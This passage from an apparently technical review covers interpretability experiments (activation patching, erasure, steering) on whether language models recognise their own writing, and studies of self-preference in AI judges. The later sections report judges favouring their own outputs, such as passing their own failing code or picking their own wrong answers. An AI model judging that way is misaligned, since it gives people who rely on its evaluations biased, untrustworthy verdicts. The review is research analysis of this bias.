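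In this example, patching along s alone has no effect because the model doesn't use it, and patching along r alone has no effect because r has the same value in both reports. Replacing the whole activation also leaves the mark at q. A patching effect is suspect if it appears for one direction but disappears when the whole activation is replaced, or if it is large even though the two original reports got the same mark.

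Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in a real language model. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people, one of whom gives something to the other. The researchers searched for a direction that would change the model's answer. They found one in the hidden layer of an MLP, and the direction seemed to represent the position of the names. Earlier analysis had shown that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task.

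The hidden layer of an MLP is a likely place for such illusions because it's much wider than the MLP's output. If the hidden layer has 16,000 numbers and the output has 4,000, at least 12,000 independent directions in the hidden layer have no effect on the output. Activations along some of these directions will probably differ between any two groups of texts. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem, and they give an example of a direction there that passed further tests of how the model used it.

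Makelov and colleagues consider it possible but implausible that both parts of the illusory direction represent the property and that their effects normally cancel. They find it implausible because their results suggest that such directions exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that pass the information along. They also think the illusion could explain why researchers can change a fact that a model states by editing a layer even when other tests suggest that the fact isn't stored there. The edit may be activating a dormant path.

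The company can reduce the risk by patching in the residual stream and by estimating the source direction from the activations of human-written and machine-written reports. Searching for the direction that changes the marks most would be more likely to find an illusory one. The company can also test the direction's components separately, as in the example above.

### When an intervention misses a real effect

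A model may have a backup for the signal. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that some later components, which normally do little, become active when researchers remove an earlier one. The grader could then give the same mark after erasure, even though it normally uses the component the company erased. A patch can trigger the same compensation. The grammar experiments in the previous section showed a related problem, where BERT could probably recover a noun's number from other words after researchers erased it at the verb.

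To check whether information about source survives erasure or comes back afterward, the company could erase source at every token from the start of the report to the mark, and at several layers at once. It should then fit a new probe to the activations just before the mark. If the probe can still predict source, unchanged marks are weak evidence about whether the grader uses it. Erasing in more places also does more damage, so the random edits used for comparison must cover the same places.

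Erasing a signal once can leave much of it in the same place. After fitting their 55 probes, Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes were also highly accurate. Because they were linear too, the result mainly shows that removing one probe's weights didn't remove all the linear information, as in the example where half of s survived. LEACE or mean projection should remove more of it. Shah and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that harmfulness may have a nonlinear structure.

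Mean projection and LEACE cannot remove a signal that is entirely nonlinear. In the previous section's example, where only a number's absolute value revealed the source, the two classes have the same average, so neither method would change anything. To check for a remaining signal, the company should train a small neural network on the activations after erasure, and a control network on the same activations with shuffled labels. If the first network identifies the source much better than the control, the erasure was incomplete.

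It can also help to replace one report's whole activations with those from its matched report, because this transfers nonlinear signals too. It also transfers any other difference between the two reports, so it can't isolate the effect of source. But if patching whole activations at many layers and tokens barely changes the marks, the company is less likely to have missed a strong effect.

### Controls

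Any edit can disturb a model, so the effect of a source direction needs to be compared with the effects of random directions. If the source direction has a larger effect than all of 99 random directions, the p-value is 0.01.

A random control edit should match the tested edit in size as well as in number of directions. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated their tests with the predicted word hidden, removing random directions barely changed the activations, whose average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.97 to 0.99. Mean projection removed the same number of directions but lowered the similarity to between 0.78 and 0.88. Some of the difference in BERT's accuracy could therefore come from the size of the change. For erasure, a fairer control would scale the random edit until it moved the activations equally far.

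Random directions are also a weak test for collateral damage. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a squared cosine of about 1/4,096 with the quality direction, so erasing it removes about 0.02% of the quality signal. Erasing the mistaken direction (0.6, 0.8) removed 36%. That would change the grader's judgments far more than erasing any random direction, even though the grader didn't use source. The company should also try directions that carry other information, such as length or topic, with edits of the same size.

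Testing the edit on unrelated tasks can show whether it affects more than grading. Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score, which is the size of the effect on the target task divided by the sum of its effects on the target and control tasks. If, on a common scale, an edit changes marks by 0.5 and results on three control tasks by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the score is 0.5. An edit that affected all four tasks equally would score 0.25. For a grader, the control tasks could include answering factual questions about a report or counting its sections, since these answers shouldn't depend on who wrote the report.

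A dose-response curve plots the mark against α. If the grader uses source roughly linearly, the curve should be nearly straight for natural doses, and reversing the sign of α should reverse the effect. If the marks move only at five times the natural difference between human-written and machine-written reports, the curve provides little evidence about how the grader treats real reports. Shah and colleagues plotted safety against MMLU accuracy at several doses. As the dose increased, Llama's safety tended to rise and its accuracy to fall, while Qwen 2 7B's accuracy stayed about the same.

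The edited model also has to remain good at its task. A safety classifier would presumably accept many meaningless replies, so Shah and colleagues also needed MMLU scores. But these scores were noisy. Erasing the main direction raised accuracy from 55% to 60%, with no obvious reason for the model's general knowledge to improve.

An edit that broke the company's grader, so that every report got the same mark, would also close the gap between human-written and machine-written reports. The company should therefore check the gap in marks between sound and flawed reports on its balanced set. In the collateral-damage example, this gap falls from 2 to 1.28, a sign that the edit had erased part of the quality signal.

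## Does a model use its signal for its own writing when it claims authorship?

If a model uses a signal for its own writing at all, it should do so when asked whether it wrote a text, which is a more direct use than favouring its own work as a judge or marking down a machine-written report. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tested this with steering and erasure in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, and much of the later work on self-recognition starts from their experiment. They used the base and post-trained chat versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a small model from 2024.

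### How well the model recognised its writing

The texts came from four datasets. For three of them, the model summarised or extracted information from news articles (CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM) or Wikipedia passages (Dolly). For the fourth, SAD, it continued the openings of documents such as Reddit posts and the EU AI Act. Each dataset provided at least 1,000 texts, with human-written versions for comparison.

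In the paired test, the model read one text of its own and one by a person or another model, then chose the one it had written. The chat model beat chance against human text on all four datasets, partly by relying on length. It tended to claim the longer text, and its own texts were longer than the human ones in every dataset except Dolly. When Ackerman and Panickssery cut all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own writing from human writing, though usually less well. It lost most or all of its ability to tell its writing from that of other chat models, so it may have been recognising the style of chat models in general.

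Predictability seems to have had almost no influence on the model's answers on SAD. The model's preference between the two texts had a correlation of only −0.04 with the ratio of their perplexities, even though picking the text with the lower perplexity would have identified its own writing in 99% of pairs.

The harder test presented a single text and asked whether the model had written it. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which "Yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after the human one, so chance is 50%. The prompt normally included the source text and the writer's instructions, and the last column gives the results without them:

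| Dataset | Chat model | Base model | Chat model, no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 57.2% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| XSUM | 61.0% | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| Dolly | 52.3% | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| SAD | 65.8% | 48.5% | 65.6% |

The chat model's result on Dolly is not statistically distinguishable from chance, and its other three results are modest. Context made no difference on SAD, where the texts are about 400 tokens long, but it did on XSUM, where each summary is a single sentence. Without context, the model was significantly worse than chance on XSUM, so the style of those summaries must have misled it.

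The probe that Ardoin and colleagues fitted to a similar Llama model did far better, separating its summaries from human ones almost perfectly.

### A vector made from correct answers

Ackerman and Panickssery looked for the direction behind the chat model's answers using 734 pairs of texts that it had judged confidently and correctly. They asked the model about each text again, this time offering two options such as "Someone else" and "Me", and balanced which option was A and which was B. The model got about 68% of these prompts right. They computed the vector from only the 290 pairs in which it was right about both texts.

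The researchers recorded the residual stream at every layer for the last ten tokens before the answer. They used the difference in mean activations between the model's own texts and the human ones as a vector. To stop this vector from favouring certain output words, they removed its component along "nuisance" directions, which they found by prompting the model to output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", and words such as "I" or "someone". The most useful vector came from the last token before the answer.

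Using only correct answers creates a confound. Let a be the shift in the average activation when the text is the model's own, and c the shift when the model is about to answer "me". In all 290 pairs, the model claimed its own text and disclaimed the human one, so the difference in means is a + c. More pairs of the same kind could not separate a from c. As with source and quality, separating them requires a 2×2 design. This one would cross the true author with the model's answer, so it would need the prompts that the model got wrong.

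The nuisance step doesn't solve this. It removes directions tied to particular output words, but the model can represent "I wrote this" before it computes which letter stands for that answer.

The vector also responds to the text itself. The passages that aligned with it most strongly were cheerful and conversational, including one about the benefits of donating socks. Those furthest in the opposite direction were rude or technical, such as an irritable Reddit comment and part of a computing paper. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that the two groups resemble the outputs that post-training encourages and discourages, respectively. The vector may therefore track an assistant's tone more than authorship. If so, a dry technical report could fall on the "someone else" side even if the model wrote it.

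Vectors built separately from the three summary datasets had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.90 with each other, but only about 0.5 with the vector from SAD. The direction depends partly on the kind of text or task, although 0.5 is still far higher than the similarity expected between two random directions.

### Controlling the claim

Adding the vector at layers 14 to 16, with a dose of 3 to 6, gave near-total control over whether the chat model claimed authorship. Steering in one direction made it claim to have written every text, including the human ones, and steering in the other made it deny writing any of them, including its own. Adding the vector at earlier layers had little effect, and the effect dropped off quickly after layer 16. Results were similar on new texts, including answers to Quora questions.

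A larger dose was less effective. At layer 16 with a dose of 10, the model claimed about 80% of human texts as its own, compared with about 35% without steering. Ackerman and Panickssery don't compare their doses with the natural variation at that token, so steering shows that the vector can determine the answer, but not how much it normally affects it.

Erasing the vector gives better evidence that the model normally uses it. When the researchers removed the vector's component at the output token in layer 16, the model claimed authorship of far fewer texts. The paper describes this as a decrease of 50% to 60%, while a figure caption gives a fall from about 50% of texts to under 30%. The two agree if the first is a relative change, which would leave the model claiming about 20% to 25% of texts. Erasing the vector after layer 16 had no effect, nor did erasing it in the base model.

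Claims of authorship fell whether or not the model had written the text, which makes the fall harder to interpret. A signal that helps the model tell its own writing from other people's should raise claims for its own texts relative to human ones, so erasing it should shrink that gap. Claims could fall for both kinds of text because plain erasure sets the component to zero, which works like steering towards "someone else" if its usual value is higher. The model's answer clearly depends on this component, but the overall claim rate doesn't measure how much the component helped the model tell the two kinds of text apart. A better test would set the component to its average value and measure accuracy.

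The controls used unrelated tasks, including a yes-or-no question about recognising people's names. Steering towards "me" at layer 16 had no effect on answers to that question, and neither did erasing the direction. Steering towards "someone else" had a modest effect at high doses, perhaps because the direction overlaps with negation in general. These controls make it unlikely that the direction just means "yes", but the researchers report no comparison with random directions.

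Informal tests suggest that the vector represents the self in general, not just authorship. When asked who Tesla's Optimus robot is, the steered model answered "I am". Some preference for particular letters also remained after the nuisance step. Steering towards "me" made the model choose A when asked which Roman numeral stands for one, although option A was V and option B was I.

### The base model carries the signal too

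On average, the chat model's own texts aligned more closely with the layer-16 vector than human texts did. This was also true in the base model, which performed at chance when asked about authorship. In both models, the response at the text tokens was strongest in layers 4 to 6, even with no question in the prompt. A probe could therefore find a difference in either model, although only the chat model could answer the question.

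In the chat model, the more strongly a text activated the vector, the more likely the model was to claim authorship. For the model's own texts, the correlation was 0.108 on SAD and 0.154 on the Quora answers, and it was about as strong for human texts. These correlations account for only 1% to 2.5% of the variation in the model's answers. The base model showed no such correlation.

The contrast is much clearer at the output token, where the correlation between the vector and the chat model's claims rose steeply from layer 14 to layer 16 and then stayed high. The base model did not show this pattern, and neither did the chat model when the researchers left out the tags that mark whose turn it is.

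Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the early layers of both models pick up features of the text, and that post-training teaches the chat model to use those features to decide whether it wrote the text. The models' use of length fits this account. Both models' choices depended on length, but the base model used this cue backwards, attributing the longer texts to someone else. The chat model, whose training had involved the kind of text it writes, used it correctly.

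The base model's failure isn't fully independent evidence. If the vector separates the two kinds of text and the base model's answers don't, those answers can't closely follow the vector in the right direction. The base model also had little or no training in the question-and-answer format, so it may have failed because it was worse at answering questions.

### Editing the text instead of the answer

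In an experiment the paper calls "coloring", the researchers added the layer-16 vector to every token of a text, at every layer, but not to the output token. This made the chat model more likely to claim it had written the text, and subtracting the vector made it less likely to. Coloring also worked in the paired test, where the model answers "1" or "2" and neither answer means "I wrote this".

Adding the vector to a text may work like giving the text a false label, such as a misleading filename. The vector came from the moment of decision, so adding it may internally mark the text as the model's own. That mark could affect how the model processes later tokens even if natural texts carry no such mark. The result may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks that the model judges authorship from the text's activations along this direction.

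Erasing the vector from the text's tokens tests whether the model needs what is naturally there, and the effect was weak:

| Test | Dataset | Trials in which the right answer became less probable |
|---|---|---|
| Single text | SAD | 55.6% |
| Single text | Quora | 58.1% |
| Paired | SAD | 52.9% |
| Paired | Quora | 55.9% |

An edit with no systematic effect would lower the probability in about 50% of trials, and the paired result on SAD isn't statistically distinguishable from that. These figures count how often the probability fell, not how far, so they aren't directly comparable to the fall in claims after erasure at the output token. Still, an edit that removed the model's main evidence should have lowered the probability in far more than 53% to 58% of trials.

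Ackerman and Panickssery had not expected the model to need the vector at this stage, because a direction derived from a few hundred short texts could hardly capture every feature of the model's style. This explanation is reasonable, and it implies that the vector is at most a small part of the evidence the model takes from a text.

### Evidence or decision?

A representation of evidence would encode a property of the text, such as its tone, whether or not anyone asks who wrote it, while a representation of the decision would encode the answer the model is about to give. Both can correlate with true authorship, and steering along either can change whether the model claims authorship.

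One would expect near-total control if the direction represents the model's decision. Any model that answers "sound" or "flawed" must represent its verdict somewhere before it answers. If the company found the direction for this verdict in its grader and steered along it, it could make the grader pass or fail every report, but it would not learn whether a report's source had influenced the verdict.

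Most of the results fit this reading for the layer-16 vector at the output token. Steering there controls the answer, erasure reduces authorship claims regardless of who wrote the text, and by the later layers the model no longer needs the component. The vector also has some connection to evidence, since it responds to a text's tone even without a question. The experiment provides strong evidence that the chat model represents "I wrote this" and uses that representation to answer, but much weaker evidence that it decides by reading the same direction in the text.

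To separate a model's signal for its own writing from its claims of authorship, a researcher can estimate an authorship direction from who actually wrote the texts and a second direction from the model's answers, then steer along each. Laubrock did this in his steering experiments. He also compared the authorship direction with 100 control directions. Fifty were random, and each of the other 50 was the difference between two random halves of a set of texts from the same source.

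### Newer and larger models

In the closest follow-up, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write one-sentence news summaries in 22 roles, such as librarian and pirate, then asked it whether it had written them. In its default role as an assistant, the model gave "me" an average probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's, although it had written both. When it judged a summary in the same role that had written it, the average was 0.78. The claim therefore depends on the role the prompt gives the model as well as on the text, and "my writing" means something closer to "writing in my current voice".

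Predictability mattered more in this model than in the smaller one, but it did not fully determine which texts the model claimed. G. measured how much more uncertain the model was about the next word when it read a role's summaries as the assistant than when it read them in that role. Across the 22 roles, this gap correlated at −0.81 with the assistant's claims of authorship. Yet the model correctly denied writing famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, which it could predict very well.

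G. also steered the model along a direction that tracks its uncertainty about the next token. He found this direction without using answers about authorship, so it avoids the confound in the earlier vector. The test used 20 of the model's own summaries and 20 human ones, and he changed the activations in the first 29 of the model's 80 layers. These are the average probabilities of "me":

| Tokens steered | Own summaries | Human summaries |
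|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| All, towards low uncertainty | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All, towards high uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only those before the summary, towards low uncertainty | Roughly unchanged | 0.71 |
| Only the summary, in either direction | 0.06 | Stayed low |

Steering the summary alone never made the model claim a human text as its own, unlike coloring in the smaller model. The two experiments used different directions, so this isn't a failed replication. The drop to 0.06 in both directions may also mean that large doses made the summary look unlike anything the model would write. More surprisingly, changing only the instructions before the summary made the model claim most human texts, so an intervention can reverse an authorship claim without changing the tokens of the text being judged.

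G. takes this to mean that the model combines several signals spread over the context. No single direction he measured at the summary's tokens had a correlation above about 0.6 with the claims. The steering results need replication because they rest on 40 summaries and he reports no comparison with random directions.

Other studies support the idea that post-training creates the link between evidence and answer, though the link can be a bad one. Asvin G. and Lindsey followed a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through its training stages. The base model was no more confident on its own text than on other models' text. It became more confident on its own text after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Later stages extended this effect to other positions.

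Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. Post-training made their answers worse on average, lowering d′ by 0.34. To trace the change on textbook summaries in two of the models, he swapped activations between the base and fine-tuned versions. From the middle layers onward, swapping activations at the tokens after the text transferred the change, while swapping them at the text's own tokens did not. In these models too, training had altered how the answer was formed more than what the later layers represented about the text.

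Larger or newer models don't all recognise their own writing reliably. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on text from all ten. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, and most of the models did worse. They were also close to chance at naming which model had written a text. Zhu, Bassman and colleagues got more positive results in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, which used six frontier models and 36,000 stories. Each model had to find the part of its own story that a model had edited, and accuracy was consistently above chance. However, a model could do this by spotting a break in style, without knowing that the rest of the story was its own.

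*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests another way self-recognition might work. Its experiments indicate that a model can compare words in its earlier turns with its activations from before those words, and so detect words it hadn't intended. This could help a model detect changes someone else made to those turns. It can't explain how Llama 3 recognised its own SAD texts in a new prompt with no context, because the activations from writing them were gone.

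## Does the signal drive the preferences of AI judges?

AI judges tend to favour their own writing, a bias that researchers call self-preference. This could happen because a judge recognises the writing as its own, which would mean that a signal about authorship affects its verdicts. It could also have other causes, so the bias alone doesn't show that the judge uses such a signal.

### What could cause the bias

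Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, and in 2024 they proposed that recognition contributes to this bias. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning strengthened both the recognition and the bias.

Also in 2024, Koki Wataoka and colleagues suggested that familiarity drives the preference instead. In their account, judges favour text with low perplexity, and a model's own text is usually very predictable to it. Such a judge wouldn't need to represent who wrote a text, and it would favour another model's text just as much if that text were equally predictable.

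The simplest explanation is quality. A strong model will often write the best answer, and a judge that chooses it is then correct.

The three explanations predict different results:

| Test | Recognition | Familiarity | Better quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise the judge's text without making it worse | Bias shrinks | Bias shrinks if the text becomes less predictable | No change |
| Compare texts that the judge finds equally predictable | Bias remains | Bias disappears | Preference remains if quality differs |
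| Compare texts of equal quality | Bias remains | Bias remains | Preference disappears |
| Tell the judge that it wrote another model's text | Judge favours that text | No change | No change |

Recognition and familiarity are the hardest to separate, because a model could use a text's predictability as a clue that it wrote the text.

### Is there a bias beyond quality?

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. The same eight models then ranked all the answers to each question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers computed

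D = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

Rank 1 is the best, so D is positive when a judge favours its own answer. If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and its writer ranks it second, D is 2. Writing better answers doesn't raise D, because all the judges rank the same text.

The average D was 1.22, and D was positive for every judge, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Using scores instead of ranks would have changed the result for GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It probably scored every answer strictly.

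The other judges' average isn't necessarily the right ranking, though, and the physicians' blinded review was still incomplete. A model can also favor its own answers because it uses the same standards to write and to judge. If those standards call for many warnings in a medical answer, it will write answers with many warnings and score them highly, even if it can't tell who wrote them.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, removed most of the room for taste by using criteria that a program can check. Judges had to say whether a piece of code would pass a given test, or whether a reply followed an instruction such as "no commas". The researchers then looked only at failures and computed

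R = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. The ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the twelve judges on the coding tests, but for only two on the instructions.

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 on the coding tests. This might be because its mistakes are subtler than those of weaker models, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how often all the judges marked them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups, but it fell to 7 in the next group and to 0 in the easiest. A high ratio on hard problems could also arise if GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes the code and misreads it again as a judge, because it would then pass its own mistake without recognising the code.

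Chae and colleagues found no overall bias in the unlabelled version of their experiment with story ingredients. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but strong selectors also got high scores from other judges. The researchers therefore fitted the model

score = β₀ + β·(own selection) + judge + selector + selection

The last three terms account for a judge's strictness, the general quality of a model's selections, and differences between individual selections. With all ten judges, the estimate of β was 0.18 on a seven-point scale. It fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. Letting β vary between all ten judges also gave no significant average bias, although the judges differed a lot.

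The selections did contain information about their source. A simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Either the judges didn't detect this information or it had no consistent effect on their scores.

Chae and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Dani Roytburg and colleagues, who attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on difficult questions. The size of the bias therefore depends heavily on the task and on how researchers measure it, but quality alone can't easily explain the results on code and medical answers.

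### Do judges favour text that they recognise?

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested the link between recognition and preference with multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model picked an option and explained its choice. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's, and the researchers kept the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. They counted self-preference as harmful when the judge picked its own wrong answer over a correct one.

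In a separate prompt, the judges also had to say which of the two answers they had written. Among pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, recognition and preference had a correlation of 0.63.

That correlation doesn't establish whether one causes the other, or in which direction. Suppose a judge would answer B to a question itself. It would pick the answer that chose B when asked which is correct, and it may pick the same one when asked which it wrote, because that answer matches its own. Its view of the question would then produce both responses, without recognition influencing the preference.

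To test for a causal effect, Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges became less likely to recognise their own answers and less likely to prefer them when they were wrong. These are the results for four additional judges:

| Judge | Correct choices when its own answer was wrong, before and after | Self-recognition accuracy, before and after |
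|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The edits are unlikely to have reduced the preference mainly by making the answers worse. The same edits had much less effect when the judge was comparing two other models' answers, and human raters found no difference in quality across 500 examples.

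Familiarity is harder to rule out because it could also explain why the edits mattered more when judges assessed their own answers. Mahbub and Feng chose small edits partly because earlier work on detecting AI text had shown that such edits change a text's probability most for the model that wrote it. Replacing two words could therefore make an answer less predictable, especially to the judge that wrote it.

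The table also suggests that recognition is not the only cause. Mistral Small recognised its own answers only 8% of the time, but it still preferred its own answer in about 73% of the pairs where that answer was wrong. The edits improved its choices more than those of the other three judges, even though its recognition accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer. This should have made both answers look like the judge's own work and eliminated any preference based on style, but recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. The researchers attribute this to the judge picking the answer it agrees with when there is no difference in style.

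They tested this by swapping the explanations, so that the judge's chosen option came with the other model's explanation and vice versa. The three stronger judges were more likely to choose the other model's correct option when it came with an explanation they had written. Style and agreement therefore both seem to matter, but a judge could prefer a familiar style without identifying its author.

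Pombal and colleagues compared recognition and familiarity more directly in nine open-weight judges. They asked each judge whether it had written each output, then grouped the judge's own outputs by its answers. On the coding tests, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judge recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't.

This is a large difference, but a judge may be more willing to identify code as its own when the code looks correct to it. It would then pass more of the failing code it identified as its own, even if that identification had no influence on its verdicts. One could check this by looking at other models' code that the judge mistakes for its own. If believing it wrote the code makes the judge lenient, it should be lenient there too.

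To test whether familiarity explains the bias, the researchers compared outputs with similar perplexity. Even among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio on the coding tests was 1.48, so familiarity probably isn't the whole explanation. This isn't conclusive, because a judge's own outputs could still be the most predictable ones within that quarter. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the ratio was 1.03, but the nine judges averaged about 1.0 even without this control, so there was little bias to explain.

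### What happens when the judge learns who wrote the text?

In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, six of the ten judges scored selections higher when they were labelled "your own selection" than when they had no label, and lower when they were labelled "another language model". Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, added 0.30 points for the first label and took off 0.34 for the second.

The effect also appeared with ordinary prose. Ten models wrote 90 research proposals, which another model rewrote in a uniform style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

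Actual authorship made almost no difference in either labelled experiment, but the design partly guaranteed this. Chae and colleagues paired selections that the same judge had scored almost equally without labels. If a judge had given its own work extra points for being familiar, this pairing would have cancelled most of them. The labelled experiments therefore show that a stated author can change a score, but not that judges fail to respond to the real author.

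Ansari and colleagues got a different result when they showed judges the names of the models behind each medical answer. Across 200 questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, a statistically significant drop. They conclude that the bias comes more from a preference for features of the judge's own output, such as style or reasoning habits, than from explicit self-identification.

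The result counts against the idea that judges need to see a name before they favour their own answers. But a judge may still recognise its own text when the names are hidden. If GPT-5.6 Sol already recognised its own answers, the names would have given it little new information.

The two studies also used different labels. "Your own selection" identifies the judge as the author, but "gpt-5.6-sol" does so only if the judge knows its own name. The standard instructions described each judge as an expert US physician, which may have made the judge less likely to recognize the name as its own.

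A model's name can also affect scores through its reputation. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Muskan Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores from all the judges and "Gemini" lowered them. If reputation moved all eight medical judges towards the same ranking of the models, they would agree more, and D would shrink even if no judge became less biased towards itself.

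### Steering a judge away from its own text

*Breaking the Mirror* is the most direct attempt to change self-preference inside a model. Barzdukas and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B judge its own one-sentence summaries of 1,000 XSUM news articles against summaries by GPT-3.5. A majority vote of three other models decided which summary was better.

The researchers called Llama's preference for its own summary justified when the outside judges all shared it, and unjustified when they preferred GPT-3.5's. In the remaining group, Llama and the outside judges all preferred GPT-3.5's summary.

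They built one kind of steering vector by averaging:

v = (average activation for unbiased choices) − (average activation for biased choices)

For the other kind, they searched for a vector that made Llama choose GPT-3.5's summary in examples where its own choice had been unjustified. They also tried fine-tuning Llama on the outside judges' verdicts and warning it about self-preference in the prompt. The table gives the share of Llama's original choices that each method reversed, with and without labels showing who had written each summary:

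| Method | Unjustified choice of its own summary | Justified choice of its own summary | Shared choice of GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, labels shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaged vector, no labels | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, labels shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised vector, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |

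A vector that removed only the bias would have a high number in the first column and low numbers in the other two. The averaged vectors instead reversed nearly all of Llama's choices of its own summary, justified or not, and left most of its choices of GPT-3.5's summary unchanged. A vector that simply pushed Llama to choose the other model's summary would be expected to produce the same pattern.

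The way the researchers built the vector could explain this. Llama chose its own summary in every biased example. If it chose GPT-3.5's summary in most of the unbiased ones, the vector mixes the bias with which summary Llama chose. The self-recognition vector in the previous section similarly mixed true authorship with the model's answer.

A real bias vector could produce the same pattern if the researchers subtracted too much of it. Suppose Llama chooses its own summary whenever d + b is above 0, where d is how much better its summary is and b is a bonus of 1 for its own work. If d = −0.5, the total is 0.5, so Llama chooses its own summary even though it is worse. If d = 0.5, the total is 1.5, and the same choice is justified. Subtracting 1 removes the bonus and reverses only the unjustified choice, but subtracting 2 reverses both. To tell whether they had subtracted too much of a bias vector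 or used a "choose the other text" vector, the researchers would need to find an amount that reverses unjustified choices but leaves most justified ones unchanged.

The vector might even push Llama to choose a summary by its position in the prompt. In all three examples that Barzdukas and colleagues print, Llama's summary comes first. If it came first throughout the steering tests, a vector that favoured the answer "2" would reverse choices of Llama's summary but not choices of GPT-3.5's. The researchers dropped pairs where Llama's unsteered choice depended on the order, but still call order effects a major confound for the averaged vectors.

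They report no comparison with random directions, so a general disturbance could explain some of the reversed choices. This is unlikely for the averaged vectors, because a general disturbance should have reversed more of the choices in the last column. It is more plausible for the optimised vectors, which reversed about half or more of the choices that the outside judges agreed with.

The outside judges' verdicts are also doubtful in the supposedly unjustified cases, which matter most. People agreed with the verdicts in only 44% of those cases, compared with 85% of the justified cases and 91% of the cases where Llama and the judges both chose GPT-3.5's summary. By human standards, then, Llama may have been right in more than half of the choices that the researchers counted as biased, and reversing 97% of those choices could have made it a worse judge.

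The table itself may also contain an error, because it is hard to see how a warning could reverse every justified choice of Llama's own summary but no unjustified ones. If the warning had made Llama choose its own summary nearly every time, the 0% and the 88% would make sense, but the 100% would have to be the share of justified choices that Llama kept. Barzdukas and colleagues do describe the averaged vectors as reversing justified choices. Still, someone should check that column against the raw results, because the case for a "choose the other text" vector depends on it.

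Even a vector that corrected only the unjustified choices wouldn't show that recognition causes the bias. The researchers built their vector from Llama's verdicts, so it could represent familiarity, agreement or anything else that made Llama prefer its own summaries.

### Steering with better controls, but without authorship

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used stronger controls to study other biases in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They tested seven judges on answers to 4,500 questions and added seven types of cue that shouldn't affect the score: a claimed source, extra length, other reviewers' opinions, citations, tone, a claim of careful revision, and the author's social identity.

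None of these is the judge's own authorship or a signal that the judge has to detect from the writing. The closest is the claimed source, which the researchers varied by putting "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of the same answer. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, "GPT-2:" lowered the average score by 0.38 points on a ten-point scale, and "GPT-4:" made almost no difference. A note that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered the score by 1.56 points.

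Xu and colleagues looked for the matching directions in the activations of three of the judges. They compared the same answer with and without a cue, using pairs in which the cue had clearly changed the score. Adding the resulting vector to the activations for an answer without the cue lowered its score, as the cue would have. Subtracting the vector from the activations for an answer with the cue brought the score back close to normal. Random vectors of the same size had an effect at least ten times smaller.

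These vectors have a similar confound to the averaged vectors in *Breaking the Mirror*. In every pair, the cue appeared together with a changed score, so a vector could represent "give a lower score" as well as the cue. To check this, the researchers swapped in vectors for different cues. These had at most about half the effect of the correct vector, but still about three to four times the effect of a random direction. The vectors are therefore partly specific to their cues, and the part they share may well represent the lower score.

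The study also found that a negative cue was often detectable in the judge's activations even when the judge's score didn't change. A classifier on the activations could tell whether an answer had such a cue with an AUC of about 0.97. Predicting whether the judge would lower its score was harder, with an AUC of 0.85 on familiar benchmarks and 0.82 on new ones.

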